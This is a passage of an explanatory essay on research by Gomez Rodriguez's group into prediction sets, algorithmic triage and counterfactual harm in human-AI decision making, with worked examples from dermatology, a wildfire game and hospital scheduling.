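A move in this game has no single right answer, so monotonicity can't speed up the search. Straitouri and colleagues instead make sure that nearby values of ε give similar results by adding a small random bonus to every score except the top one. The search splits the range in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It discards any part whose result is too far below the best result for that part to contain the best setting, then halves the remaining parts and repeats. In the run the paper illustrates, the search was allowed 30,000 games, more than people had played, so it had to reuse recorded results.

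In the experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. At the best setting, they did 29.65% better on average than people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts tiles that caught fire, so these are roughly the percentages by which losses fell. If people playing freely lost 40 tiles per game, for instance, they would lose about 28.1 with the system. The AI alone would lose about 28.8, so the human contribution would be worth less than one tile. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore comes from moving them towards the AI's choices.

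That contribution is probably real, though a little overstated. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and several settings outperformed both baselines. But the researchers picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure its advantage, which favours settings that did well by chance. Because the AI saw the same map as the players, a better-trained agent could in principle learn whatever they added, whereas a doctor who has spoken to the patient may know something that no amount of training on images would provide.

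In the March 2026 talk, Straitouri concluded from the two experiments, which had more than 4,000 participants in total, that the design achieves complementarity in practice at the optimal level of human agency. This fairly summarizes the experiments, but neither involved professionals making real decisions. One used a single collection of photographs and the other a toy game. The wildfire system also used the same ε throughout the game, although people might benefit from more freedom in some situations than in others. Larger studies with experts would be expensive, as the image study alone cost £7,150 with ordinary online participants. The talk also covered models that generate natural language as an area for future work. The design would need some adaptation for free text, which has no fixed list of options to shorten.

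### No worse than either

The group's stronger claim is that a person with such a system will, by design, do at least as well on average as the better of the person and the AI. The argument is short. Let V(s) be average performance at setting s, where s = 0 leaves only the AI's top choice and s = 1 leaves every option. At s = 0 the person can only carry out the AI's decision, so V(0) is the AI's performance. At s = 1 the system removes nothing, so V(1) is the person's. Both are among the settings that the designer can choose from, and therefore

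max V(s) ≥ max{ V(0), V(1) }

For this to work, the range of settings has to include both ends. The wildfire system includes them, apart from a small effect of the random bonus, and so does the version in the 2024 paper by Straitouri and colleagues, which always keeps the top answer. The image study did not include both, because many sets were empty at its most restrictive thresholds and participants then chose freely. Its range therefore went from free choice to restricted choice and back, which guarantees a result at least as good as the person's alone but does not guarantee one as good as the classifier's.

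The designer also needs enough data to find the best setting. If the estimate for each setting may be off by one percentage point, the setting that looks best may be two points worse than the true best. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the AI alone gets 850 right and a person using the best setting gets 855. The designer might instead choose a setting with which the person gets 835, fewer than the AI alone, despite the guarantee.

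Conditions also have to stay stable. A new camera, different patients or an updated model can change which setting is best, and so can doctors who get better with practice or stop paying attention. Because V is an average over everyone who uses the system, an unusually good dermatologist may do worse with the common setting than when working alone.

Even when all of this holds, "no worse" is weaker than complementarity. Suppose the AI in the example gets 870 cases right and no intermediate setting does better than 855. The best setting is then s = 0, where the dermatologist sees one diagnosis and confirms it. The guarantee holds, but the diagnosis is in effect fully automated.

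## When the person should keep the decision

Gomez Rodriguez objects to designing AI to replace people, yet reports that people decide better when software takes away some of their options. These positions are compatible because his group's papers treat agency as a quantity to adjust. In the wildfire paper, Straitouri and colleagues call the most permissive setting full agency and the most restrictive one no agency, and choose the setting with the highest expected reward. The reward doesn't include any value for freedom itself, so they would choose a restrictive setting over a permissive one if it saved slightly more forest.

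Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend such limits by repeating the comparison with aircraft systems that block some of a pilot's actions. The comparison shows that a professional can accept restrictions and still be in charge. But engineers design those systems to block dangerous actions, whereas a prediction set with 95% coverage removes the right answer in one case out of 20.

### Control as a value

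Other writers think control matters for its own sake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, treats the loss of human agency and autonomy as a separate risk, which includes people handing key decisions to AI and ending up disempowered or less able to think for themselves. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns against giving up autonomy for material benefits, and gives the hypothetical example of people who let an AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, uses the philosophical term "sourcehood" for the extent to which people are the ultimate source of their own actions. The test includes checking whether an assistant declines when a user asks it to make an important life decision for them.

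These arguments are mostly about people running their own lives, and they apply less well to a dermatologist who is deciding about someone else. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the dermatologist gets 750 cases right when choosing freely and 855 with the best of the prediction sets. Free choice therefore leads to 105 more wrong diagnoses. Patients bear the consequences, so the dermatologist's interest in choosing freely seems a weak reason to accept these errors.

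Accountability is a better reason. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes that AI may decide routine, low-risk matters alone, but that people must make the final decision in high-risk uses such as surgical robots, and that their choices must actually shape the outcome. A strict prediction set only partly meets this standard, because the dermatologist makes the final choice but has no alternatives when the set contains only one diagnosis.

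The system can also affect who deserves blame. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a July 2025 tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, cites the finding that when a prescription harms a patient, people hold the doctor more responsible if there was a better alternative. A strict set can remove that alternative. If it leaves out melanoma and the dermatologist picks "harmless mole", much of the responsibility should lie with whoever chose the threshold, even though the patient's file will list the decision as the dermatologist's.

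Leaving every option open doesn't fully solve this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape a person's judgement by shifting their attention and confidence, even when the person remains responsible for the final decision. With a strict set, at least part of that influence is easy to trace, because a hospital can record which diagnoses the system removed.

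### Dividing whole cases

A designer can also avoid restricting people by letting them decide some cases freely and having the model decide the rest. The group worked on this approach, called algorithmic triage, before turning to prediction sets. In the earlier X-ray example, the doctor was right on 88% of images when following the model only on the clear ones. Triage reaches the same accuracy without the doctor having to know when to trust the model, because software sends the clear images to the model and the blurred ones to the doctor.

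Abir De, Gomez Rodriguez and two co-authors began this work with *Regression Under Human Assistance* (2019), in which they developed models optimised for different levels of automation. They found that people and machines together could do considerably better than either alone. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) extended the idea to a standard type of classifier, the support vector machine. Classifiers trained to share the work with people could outperform those trained for full automation.

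In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez Rodriguez studied triage, in which a model decides some cases and people decide the rest. They proved that if people are more accurate than a fully automated model on some cases, triage always improves on that model. They also showed that the best model for full automation is usually not the best one for triage. Each training case pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce its error on that case, and training adjusts the model until these pulls cancel out. When people take over some of the cases, the pulls from the remaining cases no longer cancel out, unless the pulls from the removed cases happened to average zero. Further training can then improve the model on the cases it still decides.

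Prediction sets can work like triage. Straitouri and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the best sets may contain either a single answer or every answer. The person then has no choice in some cases and complete freedom in the others.

Ordinary triage treats each case separately, which doesn't work if one decision limits the next. For example, once a hospital gives a patient the last Monday appointment, nobody else can have it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Gomez Rodriguez, designed CoMatch for such matching tasks. A classifier gives each patient a score for each available appointment, which estimates how likely they are to attend. If the system leaves b of the n patients to a person, it makes the n − b assignments with the highest total score, without exceeding the capacity of any time slot. The person then assigns the remaining patients to the remaining places.

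A bandit algorithm searches for the best b. In each round it tries the value for which the average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. The margin shrinks as that value gets more trials. The search includes b = 0, where the system assigns everyone, and b = n, where the person does. The best value is therefore at least as good on average as the system or the person working alone, by the same argument as for prediction sets.

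In the study, 800 online participants completed 6,400 tasks and made 80,000 assignments for a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and 10 time slots with two places each. The system left between 5 and 20 patients to the participant, who had two minutes to place them. The researchers then ran the search on the recorded results.

| Participants | Best number of patients to leave to the person, out of 20 |
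|---|---|
| All | 18 |
| Top 40% | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 15 |
| Bottom 40% | 18 |

Across all participants, the combination did better than the people or the algorithm alone, but it did best when the algorithm placed only two of the 20 patients. The top group did best with no automation. The result for the bottom group means little, because those participants did poorly whenever they had more than 10 patients to place.

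The outcome depends heavily on how the researchers set up the task. They gave the algorithm inaccurate scores and showed participants more accurate ones on a colour-coded grid, to imitate a professional who knows more than the model. Even the bottom group, working alone, did slightly better than the algorithm. But a program with access to the participants' scores could calculate the best assignment exactly. The study therefore supports leaving decisions to people who have better information, if that information can't be given to the software. It tested only how many patients to leave to the person, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider which ones.

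### Cases the system makes worse

A system that improves average accuracy can still cause mistakes that the person would not have made alone. In the 2024 paper, Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm. For a single case, let R be 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

harm = max{0, R(alone) − R(with the system)}

Harm is 1 only if the person would have been right alone and wrong with the system. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the researchers again assume counterfactual monotonicity: removing wrong answers never makes a case harder. If that holds, a person who is right alone stays right whenever the set contains the right answer. This leaves only one way for the system to cause harm:

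average harm = share of cases where the person is right alone and the set omits the right answer

Before anyone uses the system, a designer can calculate this from decisions people made on their own. The 1,000-case example at 95% coverage might break down as follows.

| Person working alone | Set contains the right answer | Set omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 730 | 20 |
| Wrong | 220 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

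The average harm is 20 cases out of 1,000, or 2%. With the system, the person gets 855 cases right. The person would have gotten 730 of these right without it, so the system adds 125. Subtracting the 20 harmed cases leaves a net gain of 105.

The 2% relies on an assumption that no experiment can verify, and Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about using it when the stakes are high. They also work with the weaker, testable version, which requires only that removing wrong answers does no damage on average. Some people might then lose a correct answer while others gain one. Since people using the system can't be wrong more often in the 950 cases than they were alone, it causes at most 220 harms there. Adding the 20 certain ones gives

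2% ≤ average harm ≤ 2% + 22% = 24%

This range is too wide to be much use to a hospital. A trial of the system would narrow it. If people using it get 855 of the 950 cases right, they get 95 wrong, so the harm can't exceed 95 plus 20 cases, or 11.5%. But a trial with real decisions could expose patients to the harm the hospital wants to measure.

The researchers also developed a way to cap the harm. Under the stronger assumption, if k of n calibration cases would suffer harm, a setting is acceptable for a cap of α when

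(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration cases and a cap of 1%, the designer can accept up to nine harmful cases. The cap holds on average over calibration samples and new cases, so an individual hospital may exceed it.

A cap on harm can reduce the number of correct diagnoses. A 1% cap rules out the 95% setting in the example, which harms 20 people. At 99% coverage the set omits the right answer in only 10 cases, so it harms at most 10 people, but correct diagnoses fall from 855 to 792. The hospital would prevent at most 20 harms and give up at least 73 new successes. The 99% setting is better than the 95% setting only if harming a patient counts at least four times as much as failing to help one.

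Some people would accept that ratio. Straitouri and colleagues cite the medical principle "first, do no harm", and a patient has a particular reason to complain if the software removed their correct diagnosis. But the patients who would have gained a correct diagnosis have just as much at stake, and they are easier to overlook because nobody will know who they were.

The researchers found the same conflict in data from two studies in which people classified distorted photographs. With all five classifiers, the system caused some harm unless it left every option available. A 1% cap on harm ruled out the most accurate settings. This comparison used a formula to predict people's choices from the sets, but real choices from the image study led to the same conclusions. The definition of harm, like average accuracy, treats all mistakes as equally bad.

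### The promise about averages

Gomez Rodriguez's newer project, "Counterfact: Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines", centers on counterfactual reasoning. It will receive about €2 million over five years, according to MPI-SWS's *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Consolidator Grant*. The grant text, in CORDIS's *Advancing decision support with counterfactual reasoning*, describes models that will predict how people use algorithmic advice. These models are supposed to make possible systems that "can only increase and never decrease the average quality of human decisions".

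This promise is only about the average, so the system in the example would meet it while still causing wrong diagnoses for 20 patients who would have been diagnosed correctly without it. The 2024 paper suggests that no system that removes options can avoid harm entirely. The promise is also easier to achieve than complementarity because it compares the system only with unaided people.

The project also aims to help people learn from past decisions by showing them which alternatives would have led to better outcomes. Tsirtsis and colleagues described how pilots consider such alternatives after near misses. In one example, a pilot realises that they would not have begun to land if they had understood the controller, and resolves to repeat every instruction back in future. Such support could make people better at deciding without the system, which would be useful if the system stopped working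 well.

### When conditions change

Hullman and colleagues observe that organisations often keep a person involved because people may adapt when conditions change. A strict prediction set takes away much of that flexibility. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, the model is less accurate on its photographs, and coverage falls from 95% to 80%. Even a perfect dermatologist could then get no more than 800 cases out of 1,000 right. One who still chooses correctly 90% of the time when the shortlist contains the right answer would get 720, fewer than the 750 they would get alone. Even if they noticed that the shortlists had become worse, they could not choose a diagnosis outside them.

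The 2022 paper's answer is to let experts switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This helps, but it partly brings back the problem the design was meant to solve, because someone has to judge when to stop trusting the system. That judgement is probably easier to make once about a new camera than for every photograph. A gradual change in the patients would be harder to notice.

Another option is to update the system. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume in their 2023 paper that cases and people's decisions keep coming from the same source, and they point to methods that might relax this assumption. Hullman and colleagues describe some of these methods, which adjust the threshold when recent sets have missed the right answer too often. But these methods need feedback on the right answers fairly quickly. They are also designed to restore how often the sets include the right answer,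 which doesn't guarantee that people will choose as well as before.

A designer could instead use the lenient version, which lets people choose answers from outside the set. It did worse in the image study, but the calibration and test photographs came from the same collection, so the study tested it only in stable conditions and could not show whether this freedom helps when conditions change. That benefit would depend on how well people notice changes that a model misses, which Hullman and colleagues list as a question for future research.

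### When the model knows as much as the person

If a person knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions. They cite decades of studies in which people tended to do worse than statistical models on cases similar to the models' training data. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that complementarity may not be a worthy goal under these circumstances. This is a serious problem for Gomez Rodriguez's position, because as models improve, his group's method may more often select the setting that leaves people no choice.

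The wildfire game is a partial answer, since its players improved slightly on the AI's results without any private knowledge. But people can do this only while the model makes mistakes they can catch.

Knowledge the model lacks is a stronger reason to keep a person involved. Straitouri and colleagues mention a doctor's conversations with patients, a sports scout's impression of a player and an officer's handling of limited resources in a disaster. A model with only part of the relevant information can choose the best action given that information and still be wrong. For example, a patient might tell the dermatologist that a mole has changed since last month, which a single photograph can't show.

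This advantage may not last, since a clinic could add the patient's answers to the model's input. Its size is also hard to estimate. Hullman and colleagues say that until very recently researchers had rarely tried to give organisations ways to detect such extra knowledge. In principle, a clinic could compare patients with the same model score and check whether the dermatologist's opinion still predicts who is ill. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect that keeping the dermatologist involved will improve diagnoses.

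Even then, according to Hullman and colleagues, a healthcare organisation may want a doctor in the loop for liability reasons. It would then need to persuade the doctor to trust the model. A strict system that offers only one diagnosis would make persuasion unnecessary, but the doctor could be legally responsible for a decision they had no power to change.
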